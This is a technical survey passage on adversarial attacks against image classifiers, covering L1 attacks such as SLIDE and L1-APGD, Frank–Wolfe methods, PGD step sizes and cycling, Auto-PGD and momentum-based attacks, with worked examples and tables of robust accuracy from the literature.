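### Making L1 attacks work

With the single-coordinate step, PGD under L1 changes one pixel value per iteration. No value can change by more than 1, so the attack needs at least 12 iterations to spend a budget of 12, and usually many more. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found this too inefficient for adversarial training and designed the Sparse ℓ1 Descent attack (SLIDE). Each iteration works as follows:

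1. Compute the gradient, and ignore any pixel value that is already at 0 or 1 and would have to move outside the range.
2. Keep the largest entries, usually the top 1%, and set the rest to zero.
3. Take the signs of the entries that remain and scale them so that their sizes add up to 1.
4. Multiply by the step size, add the result to the perturbation and project onto the L1 ball.

For g = (3, −4, 0.5), keeping two entries gives the direction (0.5, −0.5, 0), which gains 3.5 per unit, compared with 4 for the steepest step. SLIDE uses a step with a slightly smaller first-order gain so that it can change many pixel values at once, about 31 on CIFAR-10. In runs of up to 1,000 steps on undefended networks, it reached a much higher loss than the single-coordinate attack when Tramèr and Boneh chose the share of entries to change well.

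They also used SLIDE to train and test CIFAR-10 networks with an L1 limit of 2000/255, or about 7.8. A network trained on L1 attacks kept 66.6% accuracy under both SLIDE and EAD, a slower optimization-based attack. A network trained on L∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under L∞ PGD at ε = 4/255, but only 19.4% under SLIDE.

SLIDE can also fail badly. On MNIST, it only reduced an L∞-trained network's accuracy to 66.9%, while a gradient-free attack reduced it to 15.0%. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which barely responds to a black pixel until it brightens by more than 0.3, so the gradient near the original image doesn't show which pixels to change.

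Croce and Hein found two further weaknesses in SLIDE, which uses the inexact projection and changes the same share of pixel values in every step. When they included the pixel range in the steepest-ascent problem, the best step no longer changed only one coordinate. Instead, it pushes the pixel value with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then the next largest, until the budget runs out. For random images and ε = 12, this changes about 25 values on average. The number depends on the image and the gradient, so no fixed share is right for every step.

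Steps that change 25 values would still make slow progress in an attack of 100 iterations. Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, therefore starts with steps that change a fifth of all pixel values and makes them sparser as it goes. After every 4% of the iterations, it counts the values changed by the best perturbation so far and sets the next steps to change two-thirds of that number. The step size starts at ε. If the steps are still becoming sparser, the attack resets the step size to ε and continues from the best point. Otherwise, it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10.

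The full version also begins in a larger ball. It spends the first 30% of its iterations at radius 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε, and the last 40% at ε, projecting onto the smaller ball each time the radius changes. High-loss points tend to lie on the edges and corners of the L1 ball, which are hard to reach from inside it, but these points are in the interior of a larger ball.

The figures below are accuracies on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 12, with 100 iterations for each attack.

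| Network | No attack | SLIDE | L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on L1 attacks | 87.1% | 66.6% | 61.3% |
| Trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks | 82.1% | 53.2% | 49.7% |
| Trained on L2 attacks (ResNet-50) | 91.1% | 48.8% | 37.1% |
| Trained on L2 attacks (ResNet-18) | 89.1% | 32.3% | 27.1% |
| Trained on L∞ attacks | 90.3% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Keeps only the strongest activations | 79.4% | 33.3% | 41.4% |

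L1-APGD was stronger than SLIDE on 11 of the 12 networks that Croce and Hein tested. The exception uses a defence that makes the loss erratic, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 20.2%. Another network, whose developers had reported 59.6% robust accuracy, had 18.2% under SLIDE and 10.9% under L1-APGD.

Some of SLIDE's disadvantage comes from changing a fixed share of pixel values at each step. On the ResNet-50 in the table, changing 10% of the values per step instead of 1% raised measured accuracy from 48.8% to 74.1%. The best share varied between networks, but L1-APGD still beat the best of five SLIDE settings on the same 11 networks. Croce and Hein also ran each attack with both projections. The exact projection helped in almost all cases, and it helped L1-APGD more than SLIDE.

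The fixed share causes a different problem in training. When Croce and Hein trained a network on 10-step SLIDE at the default 1%, it kept resisting SLIDE, but its accuracy under L1-APGD suddenly fell to nearly zero. They suspect that the network had learned to resist only perturbations of one sparsity. Tramèr and Boneh had seen similar overfitting and avoided it by choosing the share at random for each attack. Training on L1-APGD also avoided it and produced the network in the first row of the table.

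### How much L1 attacks still miss

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) tests these attacks with the usual L1 budget plus a cap on how much any one pixel value may change. The cap is easy to include in the exact projection because it only lowers the room rᵢ.

Projecting at every step worked better than running the attack without a cap and clipping the finished perturbation. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an L1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, L1-APGD fooled the network on 92.2% of images with projection at every step and on 46.7% with clipping only at the end. For FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. FMN's perturbations barely cross the boundary between classes, which is probably why clipping them does so much damage. An attack clipped only at the end also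 can't use the budget freed by clipping to change other pixels.

On an ImageNet vision transformer with a budget of 20, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed adversarial examples on at least 15% of the images. SLIDE also did better than uncapped L1-APGD on this network, succeeding on 71.1% of images.

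More computation closes part of such gaps. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, L1-APGD succeeded on 88.7% of images without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64/255. Five runs from different random seeds raised these rates to 92.4% and 94.4%. A single 100-step run can therefore miss many adversarial examples even with the exact projection. These networks had no defence, so the results do not show how far L1-APGD overestimates the accuracy of robust networks.

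### Frank–Wolfe attacks

The Frank–Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, avoids projection altogether. At each iteration, it finds the allowed perturbation v that maximizes gᵀv, and then moves part of the way towards it:

δ → (1 − γ)δ + γv

The allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. Since the step fraction γ lies between 0 and 1, the new perturbation is always allowed.

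Finding v is the steepest-ascent problem again, with radius ε instead of 1. Under L∞, v = ε · sign(g), and a single iteration from the original image with γ = 1 is FGSM. The update also contains the term −γδ, which pulls the perturbation back towards zero. Chen and colleagues, who added momentum to the method, wanted this effect because PGD tends to push perturbations to the edge of the ball. Smaller perturbations help an attacker avoid notice, but robust accuracy at a fixed ε does not depend on their size within the ball. Their attack avoids the projection onto the ball but still clips to the pixel range.

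Chen and colleagues proved that, for a sufficiently smooth loss, the attack approaches a stationary point at a rate of 1/√T after T iterations. At a stationary point, no allowed direction increases the loss to first order. Such a point can be a poor local maximum, so the proof does not guarantee that the attack finds an adversarial example if one exists.

Frank–Wolfe should suit L1 best, since v is simpler to compute than the projection. If the attack considers only the L1 ball, v places the whole budget on one pixel value, and a perturbation that starts at zero has at most T nonzero entries after T iterations. At ε = 12, however, v would change one value by 12, moving it far outside the pixel range. Croce and Hein's rule of filling the pixel values in order of gradient size solves the linear problem over the ball and the pixel range together, so a Frank–Wolfe attack could use it to find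 v.

In experiments on L1, Tramèr and Boneh found that an existing Frank–Wolfe attack did much worse than SLIDE. They attributed this to its step fraction, which shrinks in proportion to 1/k at iteration k. The first few steps therefore have most of the influence, which may leave the attack in a poor local maximum.

Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, concluded that Frank–Wolfe beats PGD. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-56 with 94.4% clean accuracy, ten steps of Frank–Wolfe lowered accuracy to 92.1%, while ten steps of PGD lowered it to 94.2%. On average, Frank–Wolfe changed fewer than three pixel values.

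This comparison is weak evidence against PGD. The largest L1 budget was 64/255, about a fiftieth of the usual 12, and neither attack was very effective. The PGD baseline also changed about 2,900 of the 3,072 pixel values in its first step, so it cannot have used the steepest L1 direction or SLIDE's sparse one. A signed step would change this many values, because L1 projection shrinks equal changes equally and leaves the budget spread over nearly every pixel. The gain per unit of L1 budget is then the average absolute gradient entry, which is 2.5 for g = (3, −4, 0.5), compared with 4 for the steepest direction. Frank–Wolfe's advantage may therefore come from its direction rather than from avoiding projection.

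The same study reports a larger advantage on a vision transformer, but the accuracies for ten steps of Frank–Wolfe are identical to those for the ResNet-56 at all four budgets, which looks like a copying error. With five steps, the transformer's accuracy was 97.21% under Frank–Wolfe and 97.28% under PGD.

*SAIF* (2022) uses Frank–Wolfe to find sparse perturbations and argues that avoiding projection prevents poor solutions that are common with PGD. For L1, Croce and Hein's results suggest that computing the projection exactly is a simpler way to avoid some of these solutions.

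Frank–Wolfe has a clearer use for norms between L1 and L2. The Lp norm raises the absolute changes to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. For most values of p between 1 and 2, projection has no simple formula, but the Frank–Wolfe step does:

vᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · min( rᵢ, (|gᵢ| / pμ)^(1/(p−1)) )

Here rᵢ is how far pixel value i can move in the direction of its gradient, and the single constant μ makes the perturbation fit the budget. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, used this step, from an earlier attack called Auto-Frank–Wolfe, to compare values of p from just above 1 up to 2. For each network and each p, they looked for the budget that would cut accuracy to a third of its original value, then measured how sparse and how smooth the perturbations were. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best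 balance of sparsity and smoothness. Because they matched the attacks by relative loss of accuracy, the experiment compares the form of the perturbations, not the strength of the attacks.

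## Step size, iteration count and Auto-PGD

An L∞ attack that takes T steps of size α can change a pixel value by at most αT. If it starts at the original image and αT is less than ε, it cannot use its whole perturbation budget. If it starts at a random point in the L∞ box around the image, αT may have to be as large as 2ε, the full width of the box, for the attack to reach the opposite side.

Common settings differ in the total distance their steps can cover. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of the paths PGD takes, uses 20 steps of ε/4, which cover up to 5ε, and describes this step size as consistent with common practice. Torchattacks' default of 10 such steps covers up to 2.5ε, but CleverHans' default of 10 steps of ε/6 covers only 1.67ε. With a random start, about one pixel value in six then starts too far from the opposite edge to reach it.

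### When PGD is weaker than FGSM

PGD can be weaker than FGSM, the single-step attack it is supposed to improve on, if its steps can't move the input far enough. This happened in an experiment on classifiers for phishing pages and network attacks, where PGD did less damage than FGSM. To find out why, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) repeated the experiment with five step sizes in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*.

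One of the classifiers is a small neural network that labels records of network traffic as normal or malicious. Rajhans and Khawarev rescaled every feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then ran 10 steps of PGD at each of ten values of ε, spaced evenly from 0 to 0.30, and averaged the classifier's accuracy over the ten values.

| Attack | Reach in 10 steps | Values of ε beyond its reach | Average accuracy |
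|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 8 of 10 | 77.6% |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 6 of 10 | 76.1% |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 3 of 10 | 72.4% |
| FGSM | ε | none | 71.3% |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | none | 67.9% |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | none | 67.4% |

PGD beats FGSM only at the two step sizes that can reach the edge of every box. The original experiments used α = 0.01.

Rajhans and Khawarev blame the rescaled features for the attack falling short, and write that 10 steps of 0.01 add up to the full ε of 0.30. The steps add up to only 0.10, so the attack would fall just as short on images. The recommended fix is to set α to ε divided by the number of steps, but this leaves no room for a step in the wrong direction. With 10 steps, a feature that moves the wrong way once ends a fifth of ε short of the edge.

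### Why fixed steps go in circles

Larger steps let PGD travel far enough, but they also make it overshoot maxima. A signed step has the same length however small the gradient is, so PGD can't slow down as it approaches a maximum. After it steps past the maximum, the gradient points back the other way, and the next step overshoots again.

Consider a two-pixel model in which the classifier errs when m is positive:

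m = δ₁ − 1000(δ₂ − 0.053)²

Raising δ₁ always helps the attack, and the best value of δ₂ is 0.053. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, PGD from the original image takes this path:

| Step | (δ₁, δ₂) | m | Gradient signs at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | −2.809 | (+, +) |
| 1 | (0.04, 0.04) | −0.129 | (+, +) |
| 2 | (0.08, 0.08) | −0.649 | (+, −) |
| 3 | (0.10, 0.04) | −0.069 | (+, +) |
| 4 | (0.10, 0.08) | −0.629 | (+, −) |
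| 5 | (0.10, 0.04) | −0.069 | (+, +) |

The first pixel reaches the edge of the box and stays there, while the second alternates between 0.04 and 0.08. Step 5 returns to the same point as step 3, so the attack keeps repeating the same two points, neither of which fools the classifier. With δ₁ at 0.10, any δ₂ between 0.043 and 0.063 fools the classifier, but this attack never lands in that range. A single step of 0.02 from (0.10, 0.04) would succeed because it lands on (0.10, 0.06), where m = 0.051.

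PGD also cycles on real networks. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD for 1,000 steps on a robust CIFAR-10 network. On one image, the attack began alternating between two points after 845 steps. On another, it settled into a loop of four points after 934 steps. All the cycles they saw were on the boundary of the box, as in the example. They attribute this to the attack repeatedly stepping toward a maximum outside the box and being clipped back.

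They also measured the cosine similarity between successive signed gradients, which settled near 0.7 in one two-point cycle. For lists of +1s and −1s, the cosine similarity is 1 minus twice the share of entries that differ. So the gradient changed sign at about 15% of the pixel values at every step and kept the same sign at the rest.

### Stopping at the first repeat

Doldo and colleagues turned these cycles into a way to save computation. Their version of PGD works as follows:

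1. Start from zero perturbation, with a fixed step size and a limit on the number of steps.
2. Take an ordinary signed step and clip the result to the box.
3. If the network misclassifies the new image, stop and report success.
4. If the new perturbation is identical to an earlier one, stop and report failure.
5. Otherwise, record the perturbation and return to step 2.

The attack can stop when it returns to an earlier point, because further steps would not find an adversarial example. In this form of PGD, the network, the image and the step size are fixed, so the next point depends only on the current one. If step 5 lands on the same point as step 3, step 6 must land on the same point as step 4, and so on. The attack has already tested every point in this loop, and the network classified them all correctly.

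The argument fails for a network that behaves randomly, because the same point can then have different gradients. It also fails for an attack with momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one, so the attack can return to a point and leave in a different direction. Even when the argument holds, a repeated point proves only that this run will find nothing new. In the two-pixel example, cycle detection would stop at step 5 and report failure although an adversarial example exists.

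With α = ε/4 and a start at zero, the perturbation to each pixel value can take only nine values, apart from those that clipping to the valid pixel range adds, so PGD must eventually return to an earlier perturbation. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which allows up to 9³⁰⁷² combinations, and only experiments can show how soon a repeat occurs.

Storing every perturbation would take too much memory, so the program keeps a short numerical fingerprint of each one. Two different perturbations could share a fingerprint and cause the attack to stop too early, but the measured robust accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection on all 12 networks that Doldo and colleagues tested. They took the networks from RobustBench and used α = ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 steps. The table covers seven of the 12 networks.

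| Network | Dataset | Reduction in total steps | Median steps, images that fell | Median steps, images that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 90.8% | 3 | 82 |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 41.7% | 3 | 578 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 3 | 34 |
| Adaptive smoothing, first network | CIFAR-100 | 1.7% | 2 | 1,000 |
| Adaptive smoothing, second network | CIFAR-100 | 1.7% | 3 | 1,000 |
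| WideResNet-28-10, extra unlabelled data | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 3 | 442 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 3 | 33 |

The attack needed about 90% fewer steps on four of the five ImageNet networks. Both failures were on networks defended by adaptive smoothing, where checking for repeats made the attack very slightly slower. Doldo and colleagues don't explain why PGD so rarely repeats itself on these networks.

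The fourth column shows that at least half of the successful attacks took three steps or fewer. Three steps of ε/4 change each pixel value by at most 3ε/4, so these attacks succeeded before the perturbation could reach the edge of the box. Nearly all the computation goes to images that the attack never breaks. On the WideResNet-28-10, ordinary PGD took 6.2 million steps, 99.8% of them on such images.

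### What more iterations buy

Researchers have long recommended a limit of 1,000 steps or more for careful evaluations. Doldo and colleagues ran their attack with limits of 500 and 1,000 steps on the seven CIFAR networks in their study. Raising the limit did not change accuracy on four of the networks and lowered it on the other three by at most 0.09 percentage points, or nine images in 10,000.

The gains are larger when the number of steps is low. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 network whose internal state starts at random. They averaged the gradient over five random runs at every step, used five restarts, and varied the number of steps.

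| Steps | Accuracy under L∞, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy under L2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.80% | 82.32% |
| 20 | 77.90% | 82.28% |
| 50 | 76.51% | 82.26% |
| 100 | 76.10% | 82.11% |

Under L∞, going from 10 to 50 steps lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, and the next 50 steps lower it by only 0.4. Accuracy can level off like this while the attack still misses many adversarial examples, as it did here. When Habibi and colleagues tested the same network on adversarial images made with an ordinary ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to 70.59%. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower it further.

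Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, report that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, unless the steps are extremely small, in which case the final result is no better. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

### Choosing a fixed step size

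The best fixed step size depends on the norm and the network. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared step sizes from ε/75 to ε on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 150 iterations and the best of ten random starts for each size. It chose ε/10 for L∞, ε/4 for L2 and ε/2 for L1, which were the best or close to the best on average.

Researchers who propose a defence also have reason to look for the step size that lowers its accuracy most. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the source of the WideResNet-28-10 in the table above, reports such a search. The usual step at the time was 0.007, a little under a quarter of ε. On this network, a step of 0.01 gave a stronger attack, while the largest step tested gave a weaker one than 0.01. The paper's robust accuracy of 62.5% was measured with the tuned attack, using more steps and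 restarts than usual.

Gowal and colleagues are more critical of fixed settings. Over a year, they tested signed steps of about ε/10 on networks for four datasets and found them "always" worse than the best alternative. With the same number of gradient computations, tuning the attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network from 89.62% to 89.03%. It lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, from 56.53% to 54.05%, but that of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by only 0.03 percentage points.

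These gains can't all be credited to the step size, because the tuning also covered the loss and the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a step. Gowal and colleagues usually began with Adam, which scales each pixel value's step by its recent gradients, and found it less sensitive to the step size than using the sign of the gradient.

### Schedules that shrink the step

The two-pixel example suggests using large steps to cross the box and small ones to finish. A schedule does this by setting each iteration's step size in advance.

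The simplest schedules divide the step size by ten at set points. Gowal and colleagues start at 0.1, then drop to 0.01 halfway through and to 0.001 after three-quarters of the steps. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses the same three values in a 200-step attack and reports that the smaller steps help most when a defence makes the gradients unreliable. Both attacks use Adam, whose steps typically change each pixel value by about the step size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 8/255, the first step size is more than three times ε and the last is about a thirtieth of ε.

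*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes the schedules of two other 100-step attacks. GAMA-PGD begins at 2ε and divides the step by ten at steps 60 and 85. The MD attack lowers it smoothly along a cosine curve:

αₜ = ε · (1 + cos(π(t − 1)/50))

This gives a step size of 2ε at step 1, ε at step 26 and almost zero at step 49. The attack then resets the step size to 2ε and repeats the same decay in the second half.

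An initial step of 2ε takes each pixel value from anywhere in the box to an edge or beyond, and clipping moves any value outside the box back to the edge. Every step of this size therefore ends at a corner determined by the gradient, unless a gradient entry is exactly zero. The attack starts to explore the rest of the box only when the step size falls.

A schedule can still be wrong for a particular network. It may cut the step size while large steps are making good progress, or keep it large long after the attack has started oscillating. Gowal and colleagues found that the right schedule depended on the optimizer, the model and the dataset.

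### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, checks the attack's progress and shrinks the step when progress stalls. The user chooses only the number of iterations, and fixed rules set the step size and when it changes.

Each iteration begins with an ordinary PGD step. Write xᵏ for the current image, η for the current step size and P for projection onto the allowed set:

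z = P( xᵏ + η · sign(∇ₓL) )

APGD then combines this step with the previous move:

xᵏ⁺¹ = P( xᵏ + 0.75(z − xᵏ) + 0.25(xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹) )

The second term is momentum. Croce and Hein included it because the early steps are very large, and they wanted each step to keep some of the previous step's direction. The first iteration has no previous step, so it is a plain PGD step.

The step size starts at 2ε. APGD also keeps a record of the image with the highest loss so far. At certain checkpoints, it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

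1. Since the last checkpoint, fewer than 75% of the steps raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

The first condition detects steps that are too large for the local shape of the loss. In the two-pixel cycle, only every second step raises m, which is less than the required 75%, so a checkpoint would halve the step size.

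The second condition catches cycles that the first one misses. Suppose the loss keeps repeating the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4. Three of every four steps raise it, which is exactly enough to avoid triggering the first condition, but the loss never exceeds 4. The second condition also requires that the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, so a newly halved step size has one full period to improve on the highest loss so far before this condition can halve it again.

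Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also goes back to the image with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps cover a smaller area, so it makes sense to search around the best point.

The checkpoints come at fixed fractions of the total number of iterations. The first fractions are p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22, and the rest follow from

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 )

Each period is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total iterations, down to a minimum of 6%. The periods are 22%, 19%, 16%, 13%, 10%, 7%, 6% and 6%. The following table lists the checkpoints for 100 iterations. Its third column shows the step size in use before each checkpoint if every earlier checkpoint has halved it.

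| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Step size | Loss increases needed to pass condition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 2ε | 17 |
| 41 | 19 | ε | 15 |
| 57 | 16 | ε/2 | 12 |
| 70 | 13 | ε/4 | 10 |
| 80 | 10 | ε/8 | 8 |
| 87 | 7 | ε/16 | 6 |
| 93 | 6 | ε/32 | 5 |
| 99 | 6 | ε/64 | 5 |

At ε = 8/255, the attack can shrink its steps from 16 brightness levels to an eighth of a level. It keeps larger steps for longer when it is making steady progress.

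The two-pixel model illustrates the rule, with momentum left out to keep the arithmetic short. Steps of 2ε = 0.2 move δ₂ back and forth between 0.10 and −0.10. The best point found so far is (0.10, 0.10), where m is −2.109. After the first halving, to 0.1, the attack returns to that point and moves δ₂ between 0 and 0.10, again without improving on it. After the second halving, to 0.05, the first move reaches (0.10, 0.05), where m is 0.091 and the classifier errs.

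APGD's step-size schedule depends on the total number of iterations, so stopping a 1,000-step run after 100 steps is not the same as running APGD for 100 steps. The first checkpoint comes at step 220 in the 1,000-step run and at step 22 in the 100-step run, so the longer run keeps its largest step size for ten times as long. Croce and Hein found that the loss rises more slowly in a longer run but ends higher.

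The constants in these rules worked well in practice, but theory does not determine them. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) uses the same step-size rule but chooses the search direction differently. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead searched for better constants automatically, using five robust CIFAR-10 networks. The search looked for settings that gave low robust accuracy and high loss, and rejected any with fewer than four checkpoints because the step size would have too few chances to shrink.

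### How much APGD improves on fixed steps

Croce and Hein first compared APGD with fixed-step PGD on four networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with each of seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, and ran APGD for between 25 and 1,000 iterations. APGD reached a higher loss than PGD with every number of iterations, and PGD levelled off whatever its step size. Adding momentum improved PGD on MNIST but didn't stop it from levelling off.

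Croce and Hein ran a larger comparison on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. They tested PGD with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, and gave every attack five runs of 100 iterations. They repeated the comparison with three losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss (the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit), and their own DLR loss, a margin loss that stays the same when the logits are rescaled.

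| Loss | Networks on which APGD beat all six settings | Average accuracy, PGD with momentum and α = ε/4 | Average accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The win counts compare APGD with whichever PGD setting turned out best on each network, which is a demanding test. The best single setting across all networks is momentum with α = ε/4, and average accuracy under APGD is one to two points lower than under that setting.

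The averages hide large differences between networks. These are the results with cross-entropy for some of the 43, using PGD without momentum:

| Network | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% | 89.40% |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra unlabelled data | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.47% |
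| "Free" adversarial training | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |

On the first three, the choice between ε/10 and ε/4 makes almost no difference, and APGD gains between 0.3 and 1.4 points. On the last two, a poor step size weakens the attack by around ten points or more. The usual advice also fails on those two, since their best PGD step is 2ε, which is the worst choice for the other four.

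APGD is the weaker attack on some networks, including the one trained with feature scattering. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so badly that following the gradient closely doesn't help, and that jumping between corners works better as a kind of "informed random search". APGD also jumps between corners at first, but it then shrinks its steps, and the misleading gradients matter more. Both methods greatly overestimate the robustness of the feature-scattering network, since AutoAttack, which includes APGD, lowers its accuracy to 36.64%.

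No step-size rule can help if the gradient vanishes. On another CIFAR-10 network, APGD and all six settings of PGD left accuracy at 78.94% when they used the cross-entropy loss, because the logits were so large that most gradient entries rounded to zero. Switching to the margin loss lowered accuracy to about 40%.

The step size has little effect on L2 attacks. On five CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist these attacks, varying PGD's step size from ε/10 to 2ε with cross-entropy loss changed the networks' accuracy under attack by at most 0.21 points, and APGD came within 0.05 points of the best PGD setting.

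### A conflicting result

Five years later, Doldo and colleagues instead reported that fixed-step PGD is often a stronger attack than APGD. They ran PGD with α = ε/4, cycle detection and a limit of 500 steps, and compared it with AutoAttack's APGD implementation, using 500 iterations and five random restarts. Both attacks used cross-entropy loss.

| Network | Dataset | Fixed-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
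| Adaptive smoothing, first network | CIFAR-100 | 45.02% | 56.48% |
| Adaptive smoothing, second network | CIFAR-100 | 40.30% | 51.01% |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 38.93% | 38.46% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 48.41% |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra unlabelled data | CIFAR-10 | 62.02% | 69.35% |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 59.05% | 70.09% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 58.38% |

Fixed-step PGD gives lower accuracy on five of the seven networks, by 7 to 12 points on four of them.

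Croce and Hein also attacked one of those four networks, the WideResNet-28-10. Both studies report 89.69% accuracy on unaltered images and similar accuracy under fixed-step PGD (62.02% and 61.86%). Under APGD, however, Doldo and colleagues report 69.35%, while Croce and Hein report 61.74% for a single run of 100 iterations and 61.47% for five such runs. More restarts can't explain the higher figure, since they can only lower accuracy.

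Gaps this large are also unusual in the rest of the 2020 comparison. With cross-entropy, APGD was at most 0.03 points worse than plain PGD with α = ε/4 on 42 of the 43 networks, and 3.6 points worse on the other. The two APGD set-ups therefore probably differed in some way that neither paper describes. Doldo and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, and there seems to be no published replication that would settle it. The newer networks in their table might be unusually hard for APGD, but that wouldn't explain the gap on the older WideResNet-28-10, and an error that affected that network could have affected the others too.

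Doldo and colleagues also object that the 2020 comparison was unfair to PGD. A 100-step run may spend many steps in a cycle, and an attack that restarted when it detected the cycle could use those steps to try another starting point. They tested this version with the same total limit of 500 steps. It lowered accuracy by 0.25 to 0.34 points on the four networks where cycles came early. On the WideResNet-28-10, it left accuracy at 61.92%, no better than the 61.86% that Croce and Hein got from five ordinary runs, so the objection doesn't change the result for the only network tested in both studies.

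On the three networks where the two attacks came within about a point of each other, APGD was stronger on two and fixed-step PGD on one. This fits the 2020 results for ordinary adversarially trained networks, on which a sensible fixed step loses little. The stronger argument for APGD is that it avoids the much larger errors that a poor step size causes on unusual defences, without the experimenter having to find a good step size. Cycle detection is useful whichever attack is stronger, because it gives the same result as fixed-step PGD with a fraction of the compute on most networks, and slower attacks then need to run only on the images that are still classified correctly.

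## Momentum, Nesterov and conjugate-gradient variants

A plain PGD step depends only on the gradient at the current point. If one entry of the gradient changes sign, the attack starts changing that pixel in the opposite direction, even if the entry had kept the same sign until then. The optimizers that train neural networks usually smooth out such reversals by using past gradients as well, and several attacks do the same. Some are designed to fool the attacked network on more images, which gives a tighter bound on its robust accuracy. Others are designed to transfer to networks whose gradients the attacker can't compute.

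### Accumulating gradients

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of gradients, g, to BIM. They called the result the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM):

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹)

The accumulated gradient starts at zero, and the attack starts at the original image. The decay factor μ controls how fast old gradients fade. With μ = 0 the attack is BIM, and with μ = 1, the usual setting, all past gradients count equally. Each of the T steps has size ε/T, so no pixel can change by more than ε.

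BIM uses only the signs of the gradient, so the gradient's size doesn't affect its steps. In a running total, however, one large gradient could outweigh all the others, and Dong and colleagues noticed that the size varies between iterations. Cross-entropy gradients, for example, are tiny while the network is confident in the true class. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm gives every iteration the same weight. Other norms would also work, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a 2017 contest in which MI-FGSM won both the targeted and the untargeted attack tracks.

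The curved two-pixel model m = −0.3 + 3δ₁ − δ₂ + 40δ₁δ₂, with α = 0.03 and μ = 1, illustrates the effect of the memory.

1. At (0, 0), the gradient is (3, −1). Dividing by 4 gives g = (0.75, −0.25), so the attack moves to (0.03, −0.03).
2. The gradient there is (1.8, 0.2), so its second entry has changed sign. Dividing by 2 gives (0.9, 0.1), and the total becomes g = (1.65, −0.15). The second entry of g is still negative, so the attack moves to (0.06, −0.06).

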